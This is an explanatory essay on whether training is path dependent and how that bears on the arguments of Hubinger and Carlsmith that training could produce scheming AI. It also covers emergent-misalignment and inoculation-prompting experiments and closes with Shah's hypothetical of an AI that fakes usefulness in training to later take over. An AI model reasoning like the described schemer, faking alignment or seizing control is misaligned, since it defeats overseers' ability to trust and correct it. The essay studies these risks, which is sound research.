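The best-known evidence for high path dependence comes from BERT, an early language model. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) took 100 copies of the same pretrained BERT and trained each one further on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the random starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT and the order of the training examples.

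All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on new examples similar to the training data. McCoy and colleagues then tested whether the models relied on a shortcut. A model can do fairly well in training by assuming that one sentence implies another whenever the second uses only words from the first. By that rule, "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this, with subject and object swapped, accuracy ranged from 0%, meaning the model always gave the shortcut's answer, to 66.2%. Random guessing would score 50%.

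Later work found that this spread of scores reflected distinct groups of models. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports a result by Juneja and colleagues, who grouped the 100 models by whether they relied on the shortcut and, separately, by which *basin* of the loss their parameters lay in. A basin is a region of low loss separated from other such regions by higher loss. The two groupings were essentially the same.

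Designers could not have told from the ordinary test scores alone which kind of model they had. The same was true in the red doors example, but here the loss, data, architecture and pretrained weights were all the same, and the outcome still varied from run to run. A fixed objective that favours a single outcome therefore can't correctly predict all 100 runs.

We can't tell from the experiment how much the starting weights and the order of the examples each contributed to the differences between models, because both changed together. The models were also reasonably consistent on five of the six main categories in the test, so they varied less than the headline numbers suggest. McCoy and colleagues also describe earlier work in which they trained six types of network 100 times each on data that fitted two rules equally well. Some types learned the same rule in nearly every run, while others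 learned different rules in different runs. Path dependence therefore seems to vary with the architecture, and a commenter on Hebbar and Hubinger's post argued that we should ask about it separately for each training process.

### Gradient descent and random sampling

The main evidence on the other side compares gradient descent with a procedure that has no training path. This procedure draws a network's parameters at random and keeps the network only if it gets every training example right. That would take far too long for anything but a tiny network, but one can estimate which functions it would produce. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) did so with an approximation that becomes exact as networks get infinitely wide.

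Mingard and colleagues then trained between 10,000 and 1,000,000 real networks per experiment on two-way classification tasks, using images, film reviews and other data. Each run stopped as soon as the network classified all its training examples correctly. They used each network's answers on a fixed set of test inputs to identify the function it had learned, and counted how often each function appeared.

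The counts closely matched the estimates for random sampling. Among functions that fit the training data perfectly, the estimated probabilities varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and gradient descent nearly always found functions from the tiny group with the highest probabilities. Within that group, training most often found the functions that were most likely under random sampling. The match held for several architectures and for variants of gradient descent such as Adam. Results differed measurably between optimisers, but the differences were small by comparison.

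If this holds in general, the path training takes hardly matters, and there is a fixed objective. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that a random network computes the function, with functions that don't fit the data ruled out. The match is exact in the two-weight model, where drawing both weights from a normal distribution and keeping only pairs with $w_1 + 2w_2 = 5$ gives the same scatter around $(1,2)$ as training from random starts.

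Carlsmith points out that the BERT results are compatible with this, because random sampling also gives a different function on each draw. If sampling were equally likely to give a model that uses the shortcut and one that doesn't, 100 runs would split about evenly even if the order of learning had no influence. To show that the path matters, one would need a split that sampling doesn't predict.

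The match is limited evidence, though, because the networks were small by present standards, they started from random weights, and the functions were defined by their answers on ordinary test data. The 100 BERT models also mostly agreed on ordinary test data, where a pair gave the same answer 93.1% of the time, and differed greatly only on unusual inputs. Scheming is a question about unusual inputs, so a match on ordinary ones is less relevant than a match on unusual ones would be.

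### When a run stops

Hubinger, who leaned slightly towards low path dependence in his talk, also cited *grokking*. In the original experiments, Power and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on arithmetic tables, such as division modulo 97, holding back part of each table. In their best-known example, the network got its training examples right within about a thousand steps but did badly on the rest until nearly a million steps. Then its accuracy on the held-back entries rose to almost 100%. Hubinger thinks the earlier part of training made no difference here, because the network ended up with the exact rule anyway. Carlsmith replies that the network may still have needed to build the rule in a certain order.

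In the two-weight model, a penalty on weight size can gradually erase the effect of the starting weights. Suppose we repeat the run from $(3, -1)$ with the earlier penalty, using $\lambda = 0.01$ and a step size of 0.05. The error on the training example roughly halves at each step, so after ten steps the model fits almost perfectly, at about $(3.77, 0.61)$. The penalty keeps pulling the weights along the line of solutions towards $(1, 2)$, but it removes only 0.1% of the remaining distance per step. Half the distance is left after about 700 steps, and less than 1% after 5,000, when the starting weights have almost no effect on the result.

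This run shows high path dependence if stopped after ten steps and low path dependence if stopped after 5,000. Hebbar and Hubinger allow that the same could happen in networks, where a route may exist from one apparent end state to another but training stops before the model takes it. Whether training is path dependent may therefore have no answer until we say how long training runs and how strong the slow pressures are.

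### Larger models

For the largest models the evidence is thin, mainly because nobody can afford to train one a hundred times. Fine-tuning an existing model costs less to repeat. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets and Distributions* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. After correcting for the noise from a finite test set, the standard deviation of the error rate between runs was 0.21 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger one, which is about 100 times the variance, on ordinary test data. Two sizes of one model are too few to establish a trend, but the result is evidence against the idea that runs simply become more alike as models grow.

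More recent work has not settled this question. The 2025 study of random networks and the 2026 introduction to singular learning theory, both discussed earlier, leave open how far their results apply to gradient descent in large models.

Two features of current practice probably make the route training takes matter more. First, developers train a language model on text and then train it further, so the later stage starts from a model that already knows a great deal. The good solution nearest to that model may be quite different from the simplest one. A commenter on Hebbar and Hubinger's post cited a finding called ossification, in which earlier training leaves a model less able to adapt to later data. Second, developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning, where the model's own actions determine which situations it learns from. A model gets no feedback on actions it never tries, so an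 early habit can prevent the feedback that would change it.

There is also evidence in the other direction. Another commenter noted that *induction heads*, parts of a transformer that continue a repeated sequence, appear at around the same point in training across a range of model sizes.

### Biases that match no function

So far the static objective has failed because of differences between runs. Two theorems show that it can fail for a more basic reason.

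Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, studied a model that fills in the missing entries of a table. The table is a product of two or more matrices, and gradient flow adjusts those matrices to fit the known entries. Their example has one entry missing:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} ? & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Any value for the missing number in the top left corner fits the data. A *norm* is a measure of size, such as the square root of the sum of squares. A preference for a small norm of any kind would keep the missing number moderate, and minimizing the sum of squares would make it 0.

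The determinant, $W_{11}W_{22} - W_{12}W_{21}$, equals $-1$ in every solution. But if the matrices start out suitably matched in size, gradient flow can't change the determinant's sign. If it starts positive, as it does for about half of random starts, $W_{11}W_{22}$ has to stay above $W_{12}W_{21}$. As the fit improves, $W_{12}W_{21}$ approaches 1 and $W_{22}$ approaches 0, so $W_{11}$ has to keep growing. It has to be about 100 or more when $W_{22}$ is 0.01, and about 1,000 or more when $W_{22}$ is 0.001. As the loss goes to zero, the matrix grows without limit, so training drives every norm to infinity instead of minimising one.

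Other static objectives remain possible. Razin and Cohen suggest that a preference for low rank, meaning few independent rows, may describe the bias better than any norm. A matrix with entries 100, 1, 1 and 0.01 is very simple in this sense, because one row is a multiple of the other.

Vardi and Shamir, in *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*, rule out much more. Their main setting is a single ReLU unit, whose output is $w \cdot x$ if that is positive and 0 otherwise, trained with squared error by gradient flow from zero. They asked whether any function of the weights is always lowest, among perfect fits, at the one training reaches. The only such functions give every nonzero set of weights the same value, so they don't favor any of those sets over another.

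An invented example shows how this can happen. Take a unit with three weights and three training examples:

- Input $(1, 0, 0)$ with answer 1, which requires $w_1 = 1$.
- Input $(0, -1, 0)$ with answer 2, which requires $w_2 = -2$.
- Input $(1, 1, 1)$ with answer 0, which requires only that $w_1 + w_2 + w_3$ is at most 0.

The last example affects training only while that sum is positive, because a ReLU unit doesn't learn from an example on which it outputs 0. Training starts just off zero, so that the unit responds to the other two examples.

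Suppose the unit learns $w_1$ very quickly and $w_2$ very slowly. The first weight goes to 1, the sum becomes positive, and the last example pushes $w_2$ and $w_3$ down equally, to $-0.5$ each. Then $w_2$ slowly continues to $-2$. The sum is now negative, so training no longer changes $w_3$, which stays near $-0.5$. If the unit learns $w_2$ first instead, the sum never becomes positive and $w_3$ stays near 0.

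We can switch between these cases just by changing the units in which we record the examples, because multiplying an input and its answer by 100 makes that example's gradient 10,000 times larger. Both cases have the same set of perfect fits, but training ends near $(1, -2, -0.5)$ in one and near $(1, -2, 0)$ in the other, because a pressure that acted only early in training had a permanent effect. A function that training minimises in both cases would therefore have to score these two endpoints equally.

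Vardi and Shamir also prove something more encouraging, which is that the size of the weights describes the bias approximately. In the example, the two end points have lengths of about 2.29 and 2.24. They prove a similar impossibility for networks with one hidden layer, with an exception for certain quantities that training keeps constant. (In the model with output $abx$, for instance, gradient flow never changes $a^2 - b^2$.)

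These models are tiny, and neither theorem shows how badly a static objective would do on a large network. An approximate objective is good enough for many purposes, such as explaining why networks generalise, but it is much less useful for predicting whether training favours a schemer or a saint. Carlsmith estimates that the schemer's goal saves perhaps 50 parameters in a trillion, so an approximation would have to be extremely accurate to be reliable on a difference that small.

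### How a route could lead to scheming

Even if no static objective is accurate enough, one can still argue that training will produce schemers by tracing the steps that lead to them. Hubinger made such an argument for high path dependence, separately from his simplicity argument. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* describes it roughly as follows.

Early in training, a model picks up *proxies*, which are goals that tend to correlate with reward, such as going right in CoinRun. It also learns facts about the world. On a hard task, Hubinger expects most of the early gains to come from these facts, because proxies are comparatively easy to find. At some point the model learns that it is in training and what the training rewards. It then knows more about what the designers want than its proxies reflect, and it would do better if it acted on this knowledge.

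Gradient descent could fix imperfect proxies in several ways. It could keep improving them until they are perfect, but each correction brings a smaller gain than the last, and to avoid scheming it would have to finish before the model understood its situation. It could replace the proxies with a pointer to what the designers want, but the model would lose reward whenever the pointer was slightly off. Or it could keep the proxies and remove their time limit. A model that wants gold coins forever, and understands training, will work out that it should please its trainers for now. It will then immediately use everything it knows about what they want, so Hubinger thinks this path is the shortest and steepest.

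In this argument, all the finished models get full reward, and the schemer emerges because of what happens during training, not because of its simplicity. As in his simplicity argument, Hubinger makes an exception for very simple training objectives, here because the model might learn good proxies early enough.

Carlsmith questions the step about diminishing returns. He asks why, if gradient descent can go directly to a schemer's goal, it couldn't go directly to a harmless goal that earns full reward. He also objects that a model whose goal is reward itself would use all its knowledge of training just as readily as a schemer would.

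Carlsmith prefers his own two route-based arguments, which came up alongside the counting arguments. In the first, a model starts with a long-term goal unrelated to scheming, and the goal leads to scheming once the model has *situational awareness*, meaning it understands that it is a model in training. Designers can work against this beforehand, for example by offering the model a choice between coins now and more coins after the episode, and penalising it for waiting. Once the model understands its situation, the same test is much weaker, because a schemer would take the coins now to look harmless. A model that has read a large part of the internet may be close to situational awareness before the designers begin. Still, Carlsmith considers the sudden appearance of a suitably ambitious long-term goal one of the weaker parts of the usual story.

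The other argument, his "nearest max-reward goal" story, is that gradient descent turns a situationally aware model whose goal earns less than full reward into the nearest model that earns full reward. On this argument, that model is probably a schemer because so many goals lead to scheming.

This has the same form as the rule for the two weights, where training from $(3,-1)$ went to the nearest perfect fit rather than to smaller ones further away. "Nearest" has an exact meaning for linear models, but Carlsmith uses the word for whatever change gradient descent will make. That comes close to the empty objective that gives 0 to the actual outcome. The argument is informative only if we can say, before training, what makes one goal nearer than another.

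Some considerations favour the harmless goals. Training has been pushing the model towards them all along. If the model has learned to want round gold things and the reward is for gold coins, then wanting gold coins seems at least as near as wanting round gold things for all time. If the model's goals are mixed up with its habits, the mixture will be about getting things done within the episode, and redirecting it towards the distant future would take more work. But this is a comparison with only one schemer's goal at a time. If there are a hundred schemers' goals around the model and only a few harmless ones, one of the hundred may still be the closest.

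### Can tiny steps get there?

At each step, gradient descent computes how very small parameter changes would affect the reward and adjusts the parameters to increase it, without searching for the nearest good model. Carlsmith therefore asks whether there is a continuous path from a harmless model to a schemer on which each small change increases the reward.

Suppose a model wants coins within the next $T$ days and has 100 days of training left. Because its proxies are imperfect, it earns 80% of the possible reward. Extending $T$ from one day to two, or even to 50, doesn't change the reward, because the model still has nothing to gain from scheming. Scheming makes sense only once $T$ passes 100, and the reward then jumps to 100%. At $T = 1$ the gradient is zero, so gradient descent doesn't start extending $T$. Carlsmith makes a similar point about a man who mostly wants to spend time with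 his family. Probably no tiny adjustment to his synapses would make him care mainly about the far future.

The picture changes if a small part of the model already reasons like a schemer. Say that this part controls a share $p$ of the decisions and gets full reward on them. The total is then

$$R(p) = 0.8\,(1-p) + p = 0.8 + 0.2\,p$$

Each small increase in $p$ raises the reward, so gradient descent will strengthen the scheming part until it controls everything. But the same is true of any other part that earns full reward, such as one whose goal is just to get gold coins. The formula also doesn't explain how the scheming part came to exist, so Carlsmith thinks this case belongs with the story in which a long-term goal appears by itself.

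He treats the need for small steps as a relatively strong objection to the nearest-goal story, but not a decisive one. People once found it obvious that eyes could not evolve by small improvements. Intuitions about what a network can't reach may also be wrong, because a network with a trillion parameters can change in a great many directions.

### Do a schemer's goals freeze?

The route-based arguments also depend on the schemer remaining a schemer. Hubinger thinks it will, because its goals *crystallise*. Once the model performs well for strategic reasons, it will perform equally well whether it wants coins, stamps or paperclips, so the loss doesn't push gradient descent to change the model's goals. He makes an important exception for "regularization updates".

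Each update on the combined objective follows $\nabla L + \lambda \nabla C$. Where the loss is flat, the first term is zero but the second isn't, so the weights keep moving. In the penalised two-weight run, there was almost no error left to correct after ten steps, yet the weights still drifted from $(3.8, 0.6)$ to about $(1, 2)$. A schemer's goal would be subject to the same kind of drift. In Carlsmith's *The goal-guarding hypothesis*, Katja Grace raises a version of this problem that doesn't depend on simplicity pressure. If many goals lead to the same behaviour, a schemer's goal is free to "float around" among them.

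This puts the two halves of the case for scheming in tension. The simplicity argument works only if the pressure toward simplicity is strong enough to choose between models with equal loss, while the freezing argument works only if that pressure is too weak to change a goal that doesn't affect the loss. Hubinger avoids a contradiction by presenting them as arguments about different worlds, since one can fairly add up the chance of scheming in each world, weighted by how likely that world is. But within one world, one can't assume a strong simplicity pressure to explain where the schemer came from and then drop that assumption to explain why its goal survives.

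A drifting goal may also remove the reason to scheme, as it did for the model whose goal training would replace with hydrogen. But if a model that wants paperclips gave up on scheming because training would make it want staples, the staple model might give up for the same reason and earn less reward, so training wouldn't favour the change. The paperclip model could then safely scheme again, so the reasoning is circular. Carlsmith guesses that if training would in fact swap one goal for the other, a model that knew this wouldn't scheme.

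Goals might change even without any such pressure. In a variant of Carlsmith's brick-stacking example, an altruist stacks bricks to earn money to give away, and a machine adjusts his neurons whenever he stacks well or badly. By the end, he may love good brickwork and no longer care about the money. Whether something similar happens to a schemer depends on how separate its goals are from its skills.

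### Which arguments need a static objective?

Hubinger's simplicity argument needs a fixed objective because it compares finished models and ignores how training reaches them. So does Carlsmith's argument that the disadvantage of a schemer's extra reasoning outweighs the advantage of its simpler goal. The strict counting argument needs a particularly crude objective that gives the same score to every model with full reward. If a network's early habits decide the outcome, we can't use any of these arguments, reassuring or alarming, to predict which model we will get.

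The route-based arguments don't need a static objective, but they do depend on whether a model understands training before its goals are right, and whether small steps lead from there to a schemer. Simplicity and speed can still matter along the way, and Carlsmith suggests that they may matter more early on, when a model has fewer resources to spare. A strong enough static preference could also undo whatever the route produced. Training might first produce a schemer and then turn it into a model that wants reward, because the latter reasons less, or it might turn a reward-seeking model into a schemer, because the schemer's goal is simpler.

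The same distinction applies to countermeasures. Designers who penalise long reasoning to select against schemers are relying on training to follow a fixed preference. Hebbar and Hubinger think this would be almost impossible to arrange if path dependence is high. But in that case designers can learn more about the finished model from an inspection halfway through training, and an early correction is more likely to last.

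People who worry about scheming disagree about whether it is more likely if the path training takes affects the final model. Hubinger argued that deception is the default whether or not the path matters. Carlsmith thinks that the path probably matters and that this makes scheming more likely. He expects that a schemer would not be chosen if training simply compared finished models, so he thinks one would most likely arise because training came across a schemer's goal early and got stuck there.

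## What do experiments on language models show about training's unwritten preferences?

Most of the evidence on inductive bias so far came from small networks or from models with two weights. Since 2025, researchers have studied the same problem in ordinary language models, where several different models would fit the training feedback and something else determines which one training produces. None of these cases involves scheming, but in some the researchers could produce the rival models and compare them, which is much harder to do with a schemer and a saint.

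### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on coding requests paired with answers that contained hidden security flaws. The models learned to write insecure code, but they also began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as suggesting self-harm in reply to an everyday question. This effect, called *emergent misalignment*, was strongest in large models such as GPT-4o.

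The loss scored only the answers to coding requests. A model that writes insecure code but is otherwise harmless (the *narrow* solution) fits these data, and so does a model that misbehaves on all sorts of questions (the *general* solution). Training moved the model partway towards the general solution, although the data did not require it.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, reproduced emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They fine-tuned separate copies on four datasets of subtly harmful answers about code, law, medicine and security, with 5,400 training examples each. They then asked each model 24 general questions, and another language model graded the answers. Before fine-tuning, 0.08% of the answers were misaligned. Afterwards, the rate was 4% for the model trained on code and 20% to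 26% for the other three. Fine-tuning on harmless answers about the same subjects never raised the rate above 1.4%.

Emergent misalignment depends heavily on details unrelated to harm. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, rewrote bad medical advice as code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. The code versions produced about half as much misalignment on average. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes models that seemed to recover from emergent misalignment after only a few good examples. Most of this quick recovery disappeared once the researchers evened out the lengths of the answers in the training data.

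### Forcing the narrow solution

Soligo, Turner, Rajamanoharan and Nanda asked why training arrives at the general solution when a narrow one is available. To get the narrow one, they added a penalty to the loss for drifting away from the original model. Kaczér and colleagues, who tested a penalty of this kind, write the combined objective as

$$L(\theta) + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\theta, \theta_0)$$

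Here $\theta_0$ is the original model and $D_{\text{KL}}$, the *KL divergence*, measures how much the two models differ in the probabilities they give to the next token. It is zero if those probabilities are always the same.

Soligo and colleagues compared the general and narrow solutions for efficiency and stability. A solution is efficient if a small change to the parameters is enough to fit the data, and stable if the loss stays low when something disturbs the parameters. The general solution was both more efficient and more stable. When they trained the narrow solution a little further without the penalty, the misbehaviour spread again.

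We can see why a smaller change might be the general one in another model with two weights. Suppose the first input number stands for what all questions have in common and the second says whether the question is about code. A coding question is $(2, 1)$ and any other question is $(2, 0)$. An output of 0 means a harmless answer and 1 a harmful one. The original model has weights $(0, 0)$, so it is harmless everywhere, and fine-tuning asks for an output of 1 on coding questions:

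$$2w_1 + w_2 = 1$$

The narrow solution, $(0, 1)$, still gives 0 on other questions, and its squared changes sum to 1. Gradient descent instead goes to the nearest solution, $(0.4, 0.2)$, whose squared changes sum to 0.2. This solution gives 0.8 on other questions.

If we add a penalty $\mu\,(2w_1)^2$ on the output for other questions, the only minimum is the narrow solution. With a very large $\mu$, training raises $w_2$ and leaves $w_1$ close to 0. If we drop the penalty when the weights reach about $(0, 0.8)$, ordinary training closes the remaining gap on coding questions by moving the weights to $(0.08, 0.84)$. The output on other questions then rises from 0 to 0.16, four fifths as much as the output on coding questions rises in this last step. Something similar might explain the fragility that Soligo and colleagues found, although the example has no counterpart to stability, because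 all its solutions are equally flat.

In this toy model the penalty acts only on other questions. Kaczér and colleagues computed theirs on the fine-tuning data, so it worked against the narrow behaviour too. They also tried a different remedy, mixing in ordinary conversation as about 5% of the data. They picked examples that were much less probable under deliberately misaligned models than under the aligned model. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers, first on general questions and then on new questions about the subject of the fine-tuning.

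| Fine-tuning data | No countermeasure | KL penalty | Selected safe examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 / 51.6 | 0.4 / 25.7 | 0.3 / 52.8 |
| Law | 25.3 / 22.7 | 2.2 / 8.7 | 0.8 / 21.7 |
| Medicine | 19.8 / 51.7 | 1.6 / 35.8 | 1.5 / 52.4 |
| Security | 26.3 / 16.8 | 2.0 / 6.6 | 1.3 / 18.2 |

Each figure comes from a single run, but the pattern is the same for all four subjects. With the selected examples, the model kept nearly all of its narrow misbehaviour and lost most of the rest, so the network can represent something close to the narrow solution, though ordinary fine-tuning doesn't find it. The KL penalty also hurt performance on harmless tasks. When Kaczér and colleagues trained models on algebra with the meanings of the operation symbols swapped, the models got 30% to 38% of the problems right after ordinary fine-tuning and at most 1% after fine-tuning with the penalty.

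*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the general solution depends on how people usually run fine-tuning by varying the learning schedule, the rule that raises or lowers the step size during training. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with several schedules and looked for a run that had both a lower training loss than another run and better behaviour on general questions. The differences they found were small and shrank as they collected more answers, so changing the schedule made little difference. But every run started from the same model, and a different starting point might matter more.

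### How far the misbehaviour spreads

Li and colleagues found that a fine-tuned model misbehaves more on some questions that allow a harmful answer than on others. If fine-tuning simply made the model evil, we would expect it to misbehave about equally on all of them. They took 822 real user prompts and measured how close each one was to the fine-tuning data in the original model's *activations*, the numbers the network computes internally as it produces an answer. They then fine-tuned the model and had another language model grade its answers for evil.

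Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between distance and evil averaged −0.73, so closer prompts tended to get more evil answers. For the models before fine-tuning, it was −0.07. Li and colleagues reported the network layer that gave the best correlation and averaged the grades over groups of up to 20 prompts, which probably makes the relationship look stronger than it is for a single prompt. Distance also did not predict how the answers changed when they rephrased a prompt or added a few random tokens to the end of it.

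They take their results as evidence against a popular explanation, that fine-tuning brings out an evil persona the model learned from human text. When they instead told the original models to be evil, the average correlation with distance nearly vanished. But fine-tuning could bring out such a persona more strongly in situations that resemble the training data, so the experiment counts only against an evil persona that takes over in every situation.

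Another of their tests fits less well with the idea that training prefers a single form of misalignment. Earlier work had found that fine-tuning on different harmful datasets shifts a model's activations in nearly the same direction, and that removing this direction makes the model behave better. When Li and colleagues removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice, the share of misaligned answers fell from 4.5% to 1.3%. But when they removed the direction they had found in a model trained on insecure code, the share rose to 15.3%. What training favours here depends on the data, at least for supervised fine-tuning, the only kind they tested.

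### Inoculation prompting

Changing the training data can also change what a model learns, even when training rewards the same answers. In *inoculation prompting*, developers train the model on examples with an added instruction that asks for the behaviour they don't want it to learn. They leave the instruction out when people use the model.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths problems whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. After training, the model answered unrelated prompts in the same way. When the researchers put "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example, the model answered other prompts in English, often in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, it answered in Spanish in ordinary letters.

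The same method reduced emergent misalignment. One instruction, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", greatly lowered the rate in models trained on insecure code, on answers that cheat at their tasks, and on odd tastes in art and music. The last dataset contains nothing harmful, and a typical answer expresses a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The models still learned the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code. For the insecure-code model, a longer instruction describing the subtle errors in its code also worked, but a closely matched one describing only ordinary coding did not, so the effect depends on what the instruction means.

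Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the training answers less surprising, so training changes the model less. The loss on an answer is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives it. For a choice between two answers, the push that this loss gives to the score of the right one is proportional to $1 - p$. Suppose the original model gives a Spanish answer a probability of 0.01 without the instruction and 0.9 with it. With the instruction, the push is then about a tenth as strong (0.1 against 0.99), even though the loss formula and the answers are the same.

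This explanation implies that the effect depends on what the model learned earlier, and Tan and colleagues tested that. They first taught a small model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish and a character called Alice writes in capitals. Then they trained it on Spanish answers in capitals, with either "You are Bob" or "You are Alice" as the instruction. "You are Bob" suppressed Spanish about as well as an explicit instruction did. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capitals, and they couldn't explain why.

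Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, tried the method on four kinds of flawed data, using small open models and, in most cases, at least five runs per result. One kind was solutions to coding problems that worked only for the example test shown in the problem. A model trained on these solutions with an instruction to write them that way later wrote more correct programs and cheated less than a model trained without the instruction. Another kind was restaurant reviews in which any mention of ambiance went with a high rating, and the method recovered most of the accuracy lost to this false cue.

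They also found a rough way to choose the instruction in advance. Instructions that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training tended to prevent it better when used in training, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four cases out of five. The fifth case was a model that didn't follow instructions to begin with. The method can be fragile. In a test on flattery, an instruction to behave as if the user's solution was right became much less effective when the researchers replaced "behave" with "respond".

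How well it works also varies between models. When Kaczér and colleagues tried the instruction about a malicious assistant on Qwen2.5-7B, misalignment fell only from 20% to 10% after training on medical advice and from 25% to 16% after training on legal advice. They report better results with a larger model.

Even where inoculation works, the behaviour may remain under other conditions. Tan and colleagues brought emergent misalignment back with a short system prompt (the standing instruction a model gets before the conversation) about writing code, a prompt they had not used in training. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) confirms this with GPT-4.1, where inoculated models still misbehaved under several system prompts, one of them harmless. So changing the training instruction may produce a model that misbehaves only in some contexts, and a tester who never tries those contexts will miss the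 misbehaviour.

### Recovering objectives from checkpoints

All these experiments infer a preference from what the finished model does. Reading the preference off the training run itself would be more direct. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) proposes a method, Obj-Disco, that seems at first to do this.

The method starts with *checkpoints*, the copies of a model that developers save during training, and the reward that training used. The reward often comes from a second neural network, so nobody knows exactly which qualities raise the reward. A language model compares answers to the same prompts across checkpoints and proposes objectives in plain words, such as "increase response length". The method keeps the proposal that best explains the part of the reward still unexplained, checks that other language models can score it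 consistently and that its score follows a regular trend over training, and then repeats the process. The result is a weighted list of objectives.

To test a list of objectives, Chen and colleagues trained a new model on it and measured how much of the original reward that model earned. Over several tasks and two model families, it earned more than 90% as much as a model trained on the original reward. When they applied the method to a reward intended to make a chatbot helpful, it found an undesirable objective, such as greater willingness to discuss illegal acts, in 59% of 34 trials. Asking a language model to guess the objectives never found one, and scoring 15 objectives written by hand in advance found one in 44% of trials. In a separate test, people who saw examples chosen by the method picked the right objective out of four only 40% of the time, so the descriptions are not very easy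 to recognise.

Chen and colleagues call these objectives implicit because the developers never listed them. But they are part of the reward, which the training code computes at every step, so in the terms used here they belong to the written objective. The method looks only at what the reward network rewards, and leaves out the penalty for drifting from the original model that such training usually includes. It uses checkpoints partly to separate the behaviour that the reward reinforces from biases the model already had.

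The method therefore can't detect a preference for schemers that comes from the training procedure. The reward depends only on prompts and answers, so if a schemer and a saint gave the same answers at every checkpoint, the method would return the same list for both. Finding the procedure's own preferences would require searching for traits that grow during training although they aren't rewarded. Obj-Disco instead keeps the traits that best explain the reward.

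### Does the same preference favour schemers?

Emergent misalignment resembles the argument for scheming in that two models fit the training data about equally well, and training reliably moves towards one of them for reasons outside the loss. These experiments make it hard to argue that such preferences matter only in toy models.

But Soligo and colleagues measure simplicity differently from Hubinger and Carlsmith. In Hubinger's argument, a simple model is one with a short description, and Carlsmith mostly counts the parameters a model uses to represent its goal. Soligo and colleagues measured how far the parameters have to move from an existing model and how stable the result is. A complicated personality can require only a small change if the model already has most of what it needs to imitate it, while a very simple goal, such as maximising hydrogen, might require a large one. This measure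 is closer to Carlsmith's story in which training finds the nearest goal that earns full reward. The experiments show that a small change can have wide effects on behaviour, but not that it is enough to give a model a long-term goal.

The dependence on data also fits poorly with the idea that training settles on the simplest long-term goal whatever the task. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the misbehaviour resembled an extension of the training examples and weakened on inputs less like them. That is closer to an agent that comes to want gold things forever than to one that ends up wanting hydrogen. But a short fine-tuning run on a few thousand examples may be weak evidence about months of training, in which a preference that acts slowly has much more time to take effect.

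Two further differences limit the comparison. The fine-tuning data in most of these studies contained bad behaviour, which then spread, while the argument for scheming assumes that the training feedback is right. The models also misbehaved openly, so a few questions were enough to expose them.

If training does prefer general behaviour to behaviour that depends on context, we can reasonably hope that this counts against a model that acts well only while someone is watching because it stores a separate habit for each situation. There is much less reason to hope that it counts against a schemer, whose single goal leads to good behaviour in training and bad behaviour later without any special rule for switching. Training can also produce behaviour that depends on context when the data make that the easier fit, as it did in the models that went through inoculation.

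In an online discussion about research on steering how language models generalise, a commenter doubted that inductive bias was the right concept for traits like these. They thought the machine learning literature used the term for something at a much lower level than scheming or respect for what developers intend. The researcher who had proposed the work agreed and said they tried to avoid the term for this reason. The researcher wanted to study directly which traits a model picks up, but accepted that the resulting theory would have to be consistent with theories of simpler cases. They also guessed that the starting model matters a great deal, because training can reuse its existing circuits.

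The work by Soligo and colleagues narrows this gap a little. They measured the size of a parameter change, which is about as low-level as a measurement can be, and it distinguished a model with a narrow bad habit from one with a broadly bad character. But they could make that comparison only because they had both models. To do the same for scheming, researchers would need a scheming model and an aligned one that were trained from the same starting model and behaved the same in training, and a way to tell which was which.

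## Should the split be kept, redrawn or dropped?

Rohin Shah gave a quiz to a group of ten or more full-time alignment researchers. In his first scenario, a company trains an AI to write changes to a codebase. Human programmers check each change, and the AI gets a reward when they merge it. During training, they always judge correctly whether a change is useful. After deployment, the AI sets up farms where it forces people to spend all day merging useless changes. The second scenario adds only that the AI had noticed it was in training and had written useful changes to win the programmers' trust while planning to take over the world.

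Most of the researchers called the first scenario outer misalignment, and nearly all of them called the second inner misalignment. But the second scenario is just the first with more information, so if the second is clearly an inner failure, the first can't be clearly an outer one.

Shah guesses that people say "outer" when a description focuses on the training process and "inner" when it focuses on the model's reasoning. Most failures involve both, so they can't be sorted this way. The researchers changed their minds quickly once they discussed the scenarios, and Shah is much less sure that they would be confused if they had time to think.

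More careful ways of sorting failures into inner and outer also have trouble with this case. Suppose we sort by whether the reward function would have scored the farms highly. If the programmers were rewarding usefulness as they judge it, the farms score badly and the failure is inner. If they were rewarding clicks on the merge button, the farms score well and the failure is outer. Usefulness and clicks always went together in training, so nobody had to decide which one was being rewarded.

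We could instead ask whether the feedback during training was bad. If good feedback means rewarding useful changes, both scenarios are inner failures. If it means rewarding useful changes only if the AI wrote them for the right reasons, the second scenario is an outer failure, because the programmers rewarded code that the AI wrote to deceive them, and the first is ambiguous. Ngo's division by cause avoids some of these problems, but Shah points out that a failure often has no single main cause.

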